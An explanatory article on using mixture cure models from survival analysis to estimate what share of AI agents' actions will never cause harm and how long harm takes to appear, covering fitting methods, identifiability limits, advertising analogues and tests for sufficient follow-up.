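# Mixture cure models for AI actions that will never cause harm

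## What it means to say that an action will never cause harm

A mixture cure model is a statistical model for events that happen to some members of a population and never to the rest. Cancer researchers used it first, to estimate what share of treated patients would never die of the disease and how soon the others would die. The same two questions apply to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as editing code, sending messages, changing settings and deleting files. Some of their actions cause harm weeks or years later, and many never do. For agents, the model would give the probability that an action ever causes harm and a separate curve for the time until harm among the actions that cause it.

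Suppose a company logs 1,000 actions by its agents and follows each for six months. By then 190 have caused harm and 810 have not. Each of the 810 may still cause harm later, or it may never do so, and the log entries are identical in both cases. An agent may have merged a code change with a fault that will bring the service down next spring, when a rarely used function runs for the first time. Or the harm may never come, because the code change was sound or because a customer deleted an agent's misleading message without reading it.

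### Actions, harms and delays

An action is one thing an AI system does that can have later consequences, such as merging a code change or sending a message. Harm is harder to define, and whoever keeps the log has to decide beforehand whether it includes events such as an outage, a complaint, or a bug that someone fixes in five minutes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to measuring how reliable AI systems are. Another is that records rarely include the exposure, meaning the number of miles, task-hours or tool calls over which the failures occurred, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. A log of all 1,000 actions includes the exposure, but nobody could estimate the share of harmless actions from a file of incident reports, since every action in the file did harm.

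The delay is the time from an action to the first harm it causes. Time for each action starts when the agent takes it, so a real log will include some actions that are two years old and others that are a day old. The follow-up, written τ, is the longest time that anyone has watched any action in the log.

An action that had caused no harm when observation ended is right-censored, meaning that the delay before any harm is longer than the time observed by an unknown amount, and may be infinite. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, list three ways this happens with patients: the study closes before the event, the patient drops out of contact, or some other event makes further observation impossible. The corresponding cases for agents are that the log closes, a customer leaves and takes the records, or a team deletes the code that the agent wrote.

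Actions that will never cause harm are always right-censored, because no harm occurs however long anyone watches. But a right-censored action may also be one that will cause harm later, and most of the difficulty comes from this. Only actions that have already caused harm can be classified with certainty. Amico and Van Keilegom (2017) make the same point about patients in *Cure models in survival analysis*. In their simulation of 300 cases, 40% were censored, and a fifth of the censored cases were uncured but had not yet had the event.

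The standard way to summarise such a record is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the fraction still free of the event at each time. For example, suppose that of five actions, one causes harm at 2 months, another causes harm at 5 months, and the other three are still harmless when observation stops at 3, 8 and 9 months. The curve starts at 1. At 2 months, one of the five actions under observation causes harm, so the curve drops to four fifths, or 0.80. At 5 months, only three actions are still under observation and one causes harm, so the curve falls by a third, to 0.53. It then stays flat until 9 months. The raw fraction without harm is three in five, or 0.60, which is too high because it treats the action that dropped out at 3 months as if it had been observed to the end. The Kaplan–Meier method counts that action only while it was under observation. This works only if the actions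 that drop out are as likely to cause harm later as those that stay.

A flat stretch like the one at 0.53 is a plateau. Reading its height as the share of actions that will never cause harm would be absurd with only two actions left on it, but might not be with two thousand. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, call a curve that ends above zero suggestive but not definitive evidence of cured individuals, since it can end there by chance even when nobody is cured.

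### The model

Write π for the never-harmful share, the fraction of actions that would cause no harm however long anyone watched them. The rest, 1 − π, is the ever-harmful probability. Write S_u(t) for the fraction of the harmful actions that are still harmless at time t. The fraction of all actions still harmless at time t is then

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t).

The first term is the never-harmful group, which stays at full strength forever. The second is the harmful group, shrinking as its harms arrive. At the start S_u is 1 and the two terms add up to 1. Given enough time S_u falls to zero and only π remains. Statisticians call 1 − π the incidence, S_u the latency and π the cure fraction. (Many papers, including those by Maller and Amico with their colleagues, write p for the harmful share, so that π in the formula above is their 1 − p.)

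Suppose π is 0.70 and the delays before harmful actions cause harm are exponentially distributed with a mean of 6 months. A harmful action that has not yet caused harm then has the same chance of causing it in the next week whether the action is a day old or a year old. S_u(t) is e^(−t/6), with t in months, and the expected outcomes for the 1,000 actions are as follows.

| Months since the action | Harm so far | Silent, harm still to come | Never harmful | Still harmless | Chance that a silent action is never harmful |
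|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 190 | 110 | 700 | 81% | 86% |
| 12 | 259 | 41 | 700 | 74% | 95% |
| 24 | 295 | 5 | 700 | 70.5% | 99% |

The company sees only the second and fifth columns. The last column is π divided by S(t), the formula that Maller and colleagues give for the probability that a patient who has survived to time t is cured. This probability rises with each month that an action causes no harm, so the evidence that the action is safe gets stronger with time. But the calculation requires π, which the company doesn't know. If 500 of the actions were harmful instead of 300, with delays averaging 12.5 months, the log would also show about 190 harms at month six. The chance that an action with no harm so far will never cause any would then be about 62%, not 86%.

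Whether an action causes harm is a separate question from when the harm appears, and comparing survival curves can easily confuse the two. A new version of an agent might have a much better record than the old one in its first year but end on the same plateau, because its mistakes are no rarer and take longer to surface. *Cure-Fraction Random Survival Forests* (2026), a method paper from November that writes the model in the same form, gives an example in which a population is split in two by some measured characteristic. A conventional test, which favours any difference between survival curves, chose a split where the curves differed markedly but the true cured shares differed by only 0.002. A criterion aimed at the cured share chose a split where they differed by 0.214.

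"Never" can mean either that harm is impossible or that the risk of it is negligible. In cancer it can be literal, if the treatment has killed every tumour cell. But doctors also fit cure models to deaths from any cause, to which nobody is immune. There, according to *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the cured are those whose risk has become negligible after enough time. Both senses apply to agent actions. A message that its recipient deleted unread cannot cause harm, while a change that looks sound, in a program that thousands of people still run, carries at best a negligible risk. The tutorial also treats the model as a description of shares in a population, not as a tool for classifying individuals. A π of 0.70 therefore means that about 700 of the 1,000 actions will never cause harm, but it does not identify which ones.

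### Where the model came from

Boag seems to have been the first person to fit such a model, in 1949. Boag had gathered records from several cancer centres in England and noticed that the survival times of patients who died of the disease followed a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail. But a large group of the patients treated early were still alive and free of symptoms ten years later, too many for the tail of that curve, and Boag concluded that "a proportion of the patients was permanently cured by the treatment". The model used a separate parameter for that proportion and the lognormal distribution for everyone else.

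Boag's test case was 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues have redrawn the data as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which levels off near 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.48. The interval excludes zero, which supports the idea of a cured group, but it is too wide to show how large that group is. The curve is flat after about 90 months except for a single death at 120.6 months, so a doctor who had declared every survivor cured at 90 months would have been wrong about at least one of them.

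An exponential distribution fitted the data for these women slightly better than the lognormal. Boag kept the lognormal because it also suited the other cancers in the collection. Berkson and Gage, who took up the model in 1952, used the exponential. The choice hardly matters for the 121 women, but it matters a good deal when a record stops early, because the estimate then relies on the assumed shape for the missing months.

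The model later spread beyond medicine. Amico and Van Keilegom mention economists studying how long people stay unemployed (some never find another job), engineers with devices that never fail, and work on warranty claims and on the re-arrest of released prisoners. In the data from each of these fields, a large group has not yet had the event, and part of that group never will.

### Why the question arises for AI

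To stop harmful actions before an agent takes them, developers need to predict which actions will cause harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of specific harms from a candidate action. The system withholds its output if the predicted odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set margin. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, address delayed harm directly. In their example, an agent plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. The update looks harmless but would break a 3D-lighting tool that the agent had set up earlier. Their guard learned from 75,180 examples, drawn from simulated agent runs and labelled by another language model, GPT-5.5, and it did well on the four benchmarks they tested. Because nobody followed real actions to see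 whether they caused harm months later, the results only show how well the guard predicts what a model judged risky.

Suppose a predictor correctly gives every action in the log a 30% chance of ever causing harm. After six months only 19% have caused any, and a team that counted the 810 silent actions as safe would wrongly conclude that the predictor overestimates the risk. Waiting longer is the obvious remedy, but developers replace their models every few months and can't delay each verdict until every outcome is known. Even a harm that does occur may be of little use as evidence if nobody can trace it to its cause. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the harm from small early errors by agents as "delayed and difficult to attribute".

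As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a mixture cure model to harm from AI actions. The 0.70 in the example is invented, and there is no measured value to replace it. Researchers have applied other survival methods to AI agents, though, and the closest work is on code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that AI agents and humans had added to 215 open-source projects, each from its merge until someone changed it or 2025 ended. They drew Kaplan–Meier curves and treated the untouched lines as right-censored, as one would in a study of harm. But their event is modification, which they call neutral, since programmers also rewrite good code to add features. An untouched line may also contain a fault that nobody has found.

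Other studies stay inside a single task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) includes survival curves for the step at which an agent ends an episode of at most 20 steps, with no later consequences to follow. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) examines the well-known curves that show agents succeeding less often on longer tasks. Analysts had read these as evidence that an agent's risk of failing declines as it works through a task. Zhao proves that the curves cannot support this, because a constant or even rising risk within each task can produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. No amount of data of the same kind would settle the question, though repeated runs of the same task can help under further assumptions. Estimating the never-harmful share, π, poses a similar problem, because a high π with quick harms can produce much the same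 early data as a low π with slow harms.

There are three views on when, if ever, to estimate π. The first is that analysts should wait until the follow-up has outlasted the slowest harm, and then estimate π from the plateau. The second is that they can estimate it earlier if they assume something about the shape of the delays, particularly the longest ones. The third is that "never" is the wrong target for a finite record, and that analysts should report only the probability of harm by a stated date, such as one year after the action.

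## Fitting the chance of harm and its delay separately

An analyst fits the model by estimating both the never-harmful share π and the delay curve S_u from a single log. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed log most probable.

### The likelihood

Each action adds one factor to the likelihood. An action that caused harm after t months must belong to the harmful group and must have had a delay of t, so it contributes (1 − π)f_u(t). Here f_u(t) is the probability density of the delay, roughly the fraction of harmful actions whose harm arrives per month around time t. An action that was still silent when observation stopped at t contributes S(t), which is π + (1 − π)S_u(t). The likelihood of the whole log is the product of all these factors:

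L = ∏ (1 − π)f_u(tᵢ) over the harmful actions × ∏ [π + (1 − π)S_u(tᵢ)] over the silent ones.

In the six-month log of 1,000 actions, the count of 190 harms fits a π of 0.70 with a mean delay of 6 months about as well as a π of 0.50 with a mean delay of 12.5 months. The timing of the harms helps a little to distinguish them. The first pair of values implies 118 harms in the first three months and 72 in the next three, while the second implies 107 and 84. If the first pair is true and the analyst has the exact date of every harm, the likelihood of the first pair will typically be about eight times that of the second. That is weak evidence from a thousand actions, and the first two views disagree about how far to trust a π that depends on it.

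### Two regressions and the EM algorithm

Actions differ, so in practice analysts let both parts of the model depend on features such as the size of a code change or how often the changed function runs. The common choice for whether harm comes is a logistic regression:

1 − π(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ·x)),

where x is the list of features and γ the list of weights that the fit has to find. For when it comes, the common choice is a Cox regression, S_u(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β·z). The baseline curve S₀ can take any shape, and a positive weight in β brings the harm forward. The features z may be the same as x or different ones. Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom (2020), in *A presmoothing approach for estimation in semiparametric mixture cure models*, describe this pairing as probably the one that statisticians use most.

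If the analyst knew which silent actions were harmful, the fit would split into two ordinary regressions, one for the chance of harm and one for its delay. Without that knowledge, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates the probability that each silent action is harmful and improves the estimate in rounds.

It starts from a guess at π and the delay curve. In the expectation step, it gives each action a weight w, the probability that the action belongs to the harmful group. An action that has already caused harm gets w = 1. One that has been silent until t gets

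w = (1 − π)S_u(t) / (π + (1 − π)S_u(t)).

The maximisation step fits the two regressions with these weights. In the logistic regression, a silent action with w = 0.2 counts as a fifth of a harmful action and four fifths of a never-harmful one. In the delay regression, it counts as a fifth of a harmful action whose delay is longer than t. The fitted regressions give an updated π and delay curve, which are used to recalculate the weights, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

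The arithmetic can be done by hand when there are no features and delays are exponential. Suppose the starting values are π = 0.50 and a mean delay of 6 months. Each of the 810 silent actions then gets a weight of 0.27, which adds up to 218 harmful actions. Adding the 190 known ones makes 408, which leaves 592 of the 1,000 actions harmless, so π moves to 0.59. The new mean delay is the total time harmful actions were observed, divided by the number of harms seen so far. The 190 took 2.5 months on average and the 218 have each been silent for 6 months, so the new mean is 9.4 months. These two values already predict about the right number of harms, so further rounds can improve the fit only through small differences in timing. The algorithm needs about 80 more rounds to bring π up to 0.69.

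On small samples, such slow progress can end in a failure to converge. Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom (2022), in *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models*, ran the standard EM software on simulated patients. In the hardest setting, it failed to converge in 73 of 1,000 runs with 200 patients and in 36 of 1,000 runs with 400. In most other settings, it failed in around 2% of runs or less.

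The Cox version also needs a rule for the time after the last observed event, where the data do not determine S₀. In their 2020 paper, Musta and colleagues follow the usual practice and set S_u to zero from that point. In an agent log, every action with no recorded harm after the longest delay seen so far would get w = 0 and count as never harmful. The rule therefore assumes that no harm will ever take longer than that to appear.

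### The probability for a single action

The probability that a silent action will never cause harm, π divided by S(t), follows from Bayes' rule. It is the probability of being both never harmful and silent, divided by the probability of being silent. Never-harmful actions are always silent, so the first of these is simply π, and

P(never harmful | silent until t) = π / (π + (1 − π)S_u(t)),

which is 1 − w. In the running example it rises from 0.70 at the start to 0.86 at six months. At twelve months, when S_u is 0.135, it is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.135) = 0.945.

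If π and the delay curve are right, these numbers describe the actions well as a group. About 741 actions have shown no harm at twelve months, and the model predicts that 41 of them will cause harm later. Chance would rarely move that count by more than a dozen. But all 741 actions have the same 0.945 probability of never causing harm, so a team looking for the 41 would have to re-examine every one. Features help only to the extent that they separate the actions. If the model uses the size of a code change, large changes may get a probability of 0.90 and small ones 0.98, but actions within each group would still have the same probability.

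### How slower harm can look like prevented harm

Doctors want to know whether a treatment cures people or only postpones relapse, and they like mixture cure models because these have a separate weight for each effect. A team that runs agents faces the same question if harms fall by two thirds in the six months after a second agent starts reviewing every code change. The reviews may have stopped the harmful changes, or subtler faults that surface later may have replaced them.

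The two effects are easy to confuse, as a made-up example shows. Take the 1,000 actions of the running example and another 1,000 that touch code that rarely runs. In both groups, 30% of actions eventually cause harm, but the mean delay is 6 months in the first and 24 months in the second. After six months, the first group has caused about 190 harms and the second about 66. A plain logistic regression that counts every action with no harm so far as harmless would estimate that touching rarely used code cuts the odds of harm by 70%, although it only delays the harm.

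A cure model makes the same mistake if its delay part leaves this feature out. It then uses one delay curve for both groups, so it can fit 190 harms against 66 only by making the ever-harmful probability nearly three times as high in the first group. If the delay part includes the feature, the model can get the right answer, but the two explanations predict similar data. The 66 harms should split about 35 to 31 between the first and second three months if delays are longer, and about 41 to 25 if delays are unchanged and fewer actions are harmful. A difference of six harms can easily arise by chance.

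Something similar happened when Musta and colleagues re-analysed a trial of high-dose interferon in 284 people who had had surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer. They first ran the standard EM fit with age, sex and treatment in both parts of the model. Treatment lowered the estimated odds of ever relapsing by 44%, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). When they removed age and treatment from the delay part and changed nothing else, the estimated effect of treatment on cure was significant.

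The proposed remedy is to estimate the cured share without the delay regression. For each patient, the method takes the height at which a survival curve for similar patients levels off, then fits the logistic regression to those heights. On the melanoma data, it gave a 67% reduction in the odds of ever relapsing (p = 0.04), compared with 61% (p = 0.01) for the earlier version in the 2020 paper. Both methods were also tested in a simulation with 200 patients, in which the delays did not follow the Cox form. For a logistic weight with a true value of 2, the standard fit was too high by 0.62 on average, and the new method was too low by 0.30. The remedy therefore reduces the contamination but does not remove it, and it works only if follow-up is long enough for the curves to level off.

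### Advertising clicks that never lead to a purchase

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same model through online advertising. Advertisers want to know the probability that a click on an advertisement will lead to a purchase, called a conversion. The purchase may come within seconds or weeks later, and most clicks never lead to one. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) describes the resulting error, in which a predictor that learns from recent clicks treats some future buyers as non-buyers.

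Olivier Chapelle's paper *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) handled this with a logistic regression for whether a purchase comes and an exponential delay whose rate depends on the features of the click. A purchase after d days contributes (1 − π)λe^(−λd) to the likelihood, and a click with no purchase after a days contributes π + (1 − π)e^(−λa). These are the factors given above for agent actions, with "never buys" in place of "never harmful". In practice, according to the paper, a click with no purchase should count as a "no" once it is older than the predicted delay, and should be left out of the training data while it is too early to tell. The model moves gradually between these two treatments, according to the weight w.

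Chapelle tested the model on real traffic logs against a logistic regression that assumes a click with no purchase so far will never lead to one, and reported that the model was effective. The advertising company Criteo released the logs that August, with about 16 million samples collected over 60 days. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) write in *Display advertising* that each click comes with 17 features and its final outcome. The model assumes that a click older than 30 days can no longer lead to a purchase. "Never" therefore means "not within 30 days", and anyone can check a prediction a month later, whereas harm from an agent's action has no such time limit.

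Chapelle's likelihood is slow to maximise on millions of clicks, so Safari and colleagues also found a faster method. They fit the simple regression that counts a click with no purchase yet as a "no", then correct it for the purchases still to come. In the running example, 19% of actions have caused harm by month six. If 63% of all harms occur within six months, the probability that an action ever causes harm is 0.19 / 0.63, or 0.30. If only 38% occur by then, it is 0.50.

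Real purchase delays rise and fall with the time of day, and their shape varies from click to click, so they are not exponential. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) therefore lets the delay distribution take almost any shape. The model places a small bump at evenly spaced points along the time axis, each with a height that depends on the features. The sum of the bumps is the hazard, the rate at which eventual buyers who have not yet bought do so. The paper compares three models on samples from the Criteo logs, each trained on 50,000 clicks from three days. It scores them by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better.

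| Model | All campaigns | Recent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as "no" | 0.357 | 0.282 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Flexible delays | 0.344 | 0.258 |

Across all campaigns, either way of modelling the delay beat counting every click without a purchase so far as "no", and the flexible curve added almost nothing. On recent campaigns, Chapelle's model did much worse than ignoring the delay, although it was slightly better at ranking clicks by how likely they were to convert. That suggests a wrong delay curve can make the probabilities inaccurate without disrupting their order. But the test was poorly suited to this question, because Yoshikawa and Imai scored predictions only on purchases made within a day or two of the click. They counted later buyers as "no", so a model that correctly predicted late purchases got a worse score.

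The flexible curve also has a flaw that matters more for harm than for advertising. A finite number of bumps has a finite total area, so under the usual survival formula some "eventual buyers" never buy. The delay part of the model can then account for some of the non-buyers that π should account for.

Advertising has since moved towards models that learn continuously from incomplete outcomes and correct them as purchases come in. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, predicted how much money a click on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao would bring in over seven days. A model that learned from each purchase as it happened scored 0.817 at ranking clicks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while one that waited the full week for final totals scored 0.806. Waiting made the data more accurate but older, and in this case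 the age hurt the ranking more than the accuracy helped it.

### Keeping "whether" and "when" apart in a neural network

Neural networks make it even easier for the two parts of the model to substitute for each other. Engelhard and Henao (2022), in *Disentangling Whether from When in a Neural Mixture Cure Model*, divide time into ten intervals and let a network assign any probability to each. They point out that such a network can leave the cured share unused. In the running example, π could be zero and the delay curve could place 19% of all harms in the first six months, timed as in the log, and the other 81% later. Each observed harm and each silent action would then contribute the same factor as before, so the likelihood would be identical, even though the original version has 700 actions that will never cause harm and this one has none.

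To address this, Engelhard and Henao have the network learn three summaries of the features, one used only to predict whether the event comes, one used only to predict when, and one used for both. A penalty in training pushes the "when" summary to be similar for people who had the event and people who did not, so that it carries as little information as possible about who is susceptible. The penalty uses the observed event as a stand-in for susceptibility because nobody knows who is susceptible and who is cured. Engelhard and Henao acknowledge that the condition under which this works is not guaranteed to hold.

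The stand-in could cause its own problem in a short log, because actions that are slow to cause harm are more common among those with no recorded harm. A feature that only delays harm will therefore differ between the two groups. The penalty would then discourage the network from using that feature to predict the delay, even though it should be used there.

Engelhard and Henao tested the method on the records of 2,402 cancer patients and 9,105 seriously ill hospital patients. They simulated which patients were susceptible so that they could check the answers. They also simulated the event times in half of the tests and used the real ones in the other half. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen susceptible patient above a randomly chosen cured one.

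| Model | Cancer, simulated times | Hospital, simulated times | Cancer, real times | Hospital, real times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural cure model with the penalty | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Neural cure model without it | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Neural survival model, nobody cured | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Classifier, silence counts as "no" | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Both cure models were clearly better at picking out the susceptible patients when the times were simulated. With real times, even the classifier that ignored delays did as well as they did. The penalty made little difference to the scores in any column, but it did improve the sorting of features into those that affect whether the event happens and those that affect when. That sorting is the harder problem for a team that wants to know whether its reviews prevent harm or postpone it. A weak penalty sorted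 the features badly, however, and a very strong one made training unstable.

They then applied the method to 37,896 people from three heart studies, of whom 1,543 had a stroke. Age was the strongest predictor of when a stroke happens and the weakest predictor of whether one ever happens. An enlarged left heart chamber was the strongest predictor of whether a stroke ever happens, and among the weakest predictors of when. This division is medically plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from these data, because nobody knows which of the people without a stroke would have had one later.

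## First view: wait until follow-up outlasts the slowest harm

Maller and Zhou, two statisticians who worked out much of the theory of cure models in the 1990s, proposed a way to fit the model without assuming anything about the shape of the delay curve. Other methods need that curve, but a log contains no data on it beyond the day when observation stopped. In Maller and Zhou's method, the analyst draws the Kaplan–Meier curve and takes the height of its final plateau as the never-harmful share π. This works only if observation lasts at least as long as the slowest harm takes to arrive, a condition they named sufficient follow-up. On this view, the analyst should not estimate π until that condition is met.

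### Why a short record cannot fix the share

The case for waiting rests on a short proof. Suppose that watching stops at time τ, and that the log is so large that the analyst knows S(t), the fraction of actions still harmless, exactly at every time up to τ. Pick any number π* from 0 to S(τ) and define a delay curve

S_u*(t) = (S(t) − π*) / (1 − π*) for t up to τ.

This curve starts at 1, never rises, and is still at or above zero at τ, so it is a valid delay curve. After τ, it can fall to zero in any way. Substituting π* and this curve into the model gives π* + (1 − π*)S_u*(t), which equals S(t) up to τ. A model with the share π* therefore predicts the same record as the true model, and the two differ only after τ, when follow-up has ended.

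In the running example, 81% of the 1,000 actions are still harmless at six months, so any π from 0 to 0.81 will do. Four of the possibilities are:

| Never-harmful share π | Harmful actions | Harm within six months | Harm later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 190 | 810 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 190 | 310 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 190 | 110 |
| 0.81 | 190 | 190 | 0 |

The dates of the 190 harms fit a π of 0.70 better than 0.50 only if delays are assumed to be exponential. If the delay curve can take any shape, all four rows fit the dates equally well.

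Observing more actions would not narrow the range for π. With 1,000 actions, the figure of 0.81 has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points. A million actions would cut that error to less than a tenth of a point, but π could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.81. Longer follow-up lowers the top of the range, to 0.74 after a year and 0.705 after two. The bottom stays at zero because every action that has not yet caused harm might do so later.

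So the analyst has to wait and also assume that no harm takes longer than τ. If that is true, S_u(τ) is zero and S(τ) equals π, so the plateau estimates π. Maller and colleagues cite a theorem that the Kaplan–Meier plateau converges to the true share in large samples if and only if follow-up is sufficient. The first view therefore makes an assumption only about the longest delay, and people who know the system may have a fair idea of that.

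A second argument for waiting is that reading a plateau too early counts actions with slow harms as harmless, which makes agents look safer than they are. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, consider wrongly assuming that follow-up is sufficient a more serious mistake than wrongly doubting it. An analyst who isn't sure whether follow-up is sufficient can still report the top of the range, which requires no assumption about delays. At six months, at most 81% of the actions are never harmful, give or take chance error.

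Taken literally, though, the condition can never hold in the running example, because an exponential delay has no maximum and a few harms could always come later. Maller and colleagues accept such distributions as approximations when very long delays are improbable enough to ignore. In the example, fewer than 2% of the actions that will cause harm have not yet done so after two years.

### The gap after the last harm

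A long flat stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve suggests that harms have stopped occurring. In 1992 and 1994, Maller and Zhou based a test for this on the gap between the last recorded harm and the last observation. If harms are still occurring when follow-up ends, one will probably have occurred just before the end, and the gap shrinks towards zero as more actions are logged. In the six-month log, harms are still occurring at about 18 a month, so the gap would typically be a day or two. If follow-up has outlasted the slowest harm, the gap stays above zero however many actions the log contains.

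Whether a gap is long depends on how fast events were arriving before it. The test counts the events in a window that is as long as the gap and ends at the last event, which is included in the count. If N of the n actions have events in that window, the estimated chance of a gap this long when follow-up is insufficient is (1 − N/n)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−N). When N is 3, this chance is about 0.05, the usual threshold.

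Maller and Zhou noticed that this test could pass too many short records. In 1996 they proposed another, now called the q_n test, which uses the same window but leaves out the last event and compares the count with a stricter critical value. At first that value had to come from simulations. In *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (2021), Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar derived the distribution of the count. If follow-up is too short, then in large samples with a common pattern of censoring, the chance of finding k or more events in the window is (3/4)^k, whatever the distribution of delays.

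The three quarters can be explained with a log in which agents act at a steady pace until it closes. The company has watched its oldest actions for the full period τ and its newest for only a few hours, so the number of actions still under watch falls steadily to zero as the delay approaches τ. The expected number of harms recorded within a distance x of τ then grows with x². If the last harm came x before τ, there should be four times as many harms within 2x of τ as within x, so three quarters of them should fall in the window, which lies between x and 2x from τ. Counting backwards from the last harm, each further one has a three-in-four chance of falling inside the window.

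About 5.6% of such records would contain ten or more events by chance, and the formal critical value is 9.41. The original gap test was lenient, since three events including the last are enough to pass it. By the same formula, in large logs of this kind, 56% of the records that are too short pass.

Both tests take insufficient follow-up as the null hypothesis and are designed to limit the chance of wrongly calling it sufficient. A variant that Shen proposed in 2000 works the same way but uses the ratio of the two final times instead of their difference. Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar describe a 2018 project that applied the q_n test and Shen's to four outcomes in each of 33 cancers, with 11,160 patients, to advise others on which outcomes had enough follow-up. No published study appears to have run such a test on a log of AI actions.

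### Where these tests fail

The q_n test also passes records with too little follow-up more often than it should. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023), Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom simulated such records, in samples of 400 to 1,800 patients, and applied the test at the 5% level. When about a fifth of the delays were longer than the follow-up, the test wrongly passed roughly 9% to 11% of the records, about twice the intended rate. When follow-up was longer and only 3% of delays exceeded it, the test passed 15% to 21%. The first result is more worrying despite the lower error rate, because a fifth of the harm was still to come, whereas a plateau that misses 3% of the harm is nearly right.

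Klebanov and Yakovlev raised another objection in 2007, that a test can find follow-up sufficient in one record but insufficient in a longer version of it. Yuen and Musta give an example with 1,233 breast cancer patients from American registries, followed for up to 347 months. They cut the record at ten points and tested each version. At 300 months, the gap test gave a p-value of 0.368, so follow-up looked insufficient. At 320 months the p-value was 0.018 and follow-up looked sufficient, but at 340 months it was 0.999 and follow-up looked insufficient again. The result at 320 months was certainly wrong, because one patient died of the disease at 341 months. The q_n test did better here and found follow-up insufficient at every cut.

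The count jumps like this because it depends so heavily on the last event. One late harm shortens the gap, and the shorter window may then be almost empty. Maller and colleagues acknowledge that their statistic is very sensitive to one or a few late failures. An agent log could easily contain such a harm by mistake, for instance if someone blamed an outage on an unrelated two-year-old code change.

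A lull in the harms is more dangerous because the record contains no sign that more will follow. The theory behind the q_n test requires that if follow-up is too short, events are still occurring when it ends, which is plausible for cancer. But suppose that an agent's code changes cause outages either within three months or only when the company closes its annual accounts and a set of rarely used functions runs. After ten months, the curve has been flat for seven, and the log would pass any test that looks for a long plateau. The year-end failures then occur all at once. Before using any test, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues ask clinicians whether to expect late failures. Engineers could answer the same question about an agent's work by listing what runs only once a year.

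The q_n test can also be slow to pass a record that is already good enough. If the company in the running example watches all 1,000 actions for the same length of time, the last of the 300 harms typically occurs after about three years. The gap then has to grow until the window behind it contains enough harms, so the record would typically take more than four years to pass. The plateau was already within half a percentage point of the true value after two years.

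### Starting from the opposite presumption

Xie and colleagues reversed the hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that follow-up is sufficient, so their test limits the chance of wrongly calling follow-up too short. The test compares two estimates of the cured share. The first is the height of the plateau, and the second comes from extending the curve past the end of the record, using a mathematical result about the tails of common delay distributions. The two should agree if follow-up is sufficient, but the second will be lower if the curve is still falling.

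They tried this on the records of 8,618 black women with breast cancer, which covered almost 19 years. The plateau was 0.656 and the extended estimate was 0.577, a difference just large enough to reject the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient (p = 0.046). The q_n test gave a consistent result, with no evidence that follow-up was sufficient (p = 0.42).

A small log can pass the reversed test because it has too little data to show that follow-up is insufficient. In one set of simulations with exponential delays, 30% of patients were cured and about 14% of the delays were longer than the follow-up. The test detected the insufficient follow-up in only 20% of samples of 400 patients, compared with 70% of samples of 1,800. Yuen and Musta recommend the test when the plateau and medical knowledge already suggest that follow-up is sufficient, and the older presumption when there is real doubt.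 With a new kind of agent, there is nearly always real doubt. The extended estimate also depends on an assumption about the tail of the delays, which the first view was meant to avoid.

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, start from the same presumption but compare the plateau with the cured share from a fitted Weibull curve, a flexible relative of the exponential. They also estimate how long the follow-up should have been. In a group of prostate cancer patients followed for at most 6.9 years, the test rejected sufficient follow-up (p = 0.035). On the fitted curve, 99% of the eventual events would have occurred by 23.8 years. In 78 patients with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form that tends to recur early, the same 99% standard required 65 months of follow-up, and the longest observation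 was 163 months.

With exponential delays, the time until a fraction ε of the harm remains is the mean delay multiplied by −log ε. In the running example, 1% remains after 28 months. But a mean delay of 12.5 months fits the six-month count just as well, and it implies a wait of 58 months. The estimated wait therefore depends on the part of the curve not yet observed. The estimate is useful for planning, but a company that stopped at 28 months because of an early fit would be assuming what it was supposed to check.

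### Allowing one harm in a hundred to come later

Yuen and Musta object to the strict condition itself. Cancer can return after 20 years in rare cases, so no realistic trial outlasts every possible relapse. They call follow-up "practically" sufficient when only a small fraction ε of the events, such as 1%, would happen after it ends. The plateau then overstates π by at most ε(1 − π), which is 0.003 in the running example, far less than the chance error in a log of 1,000 actions.

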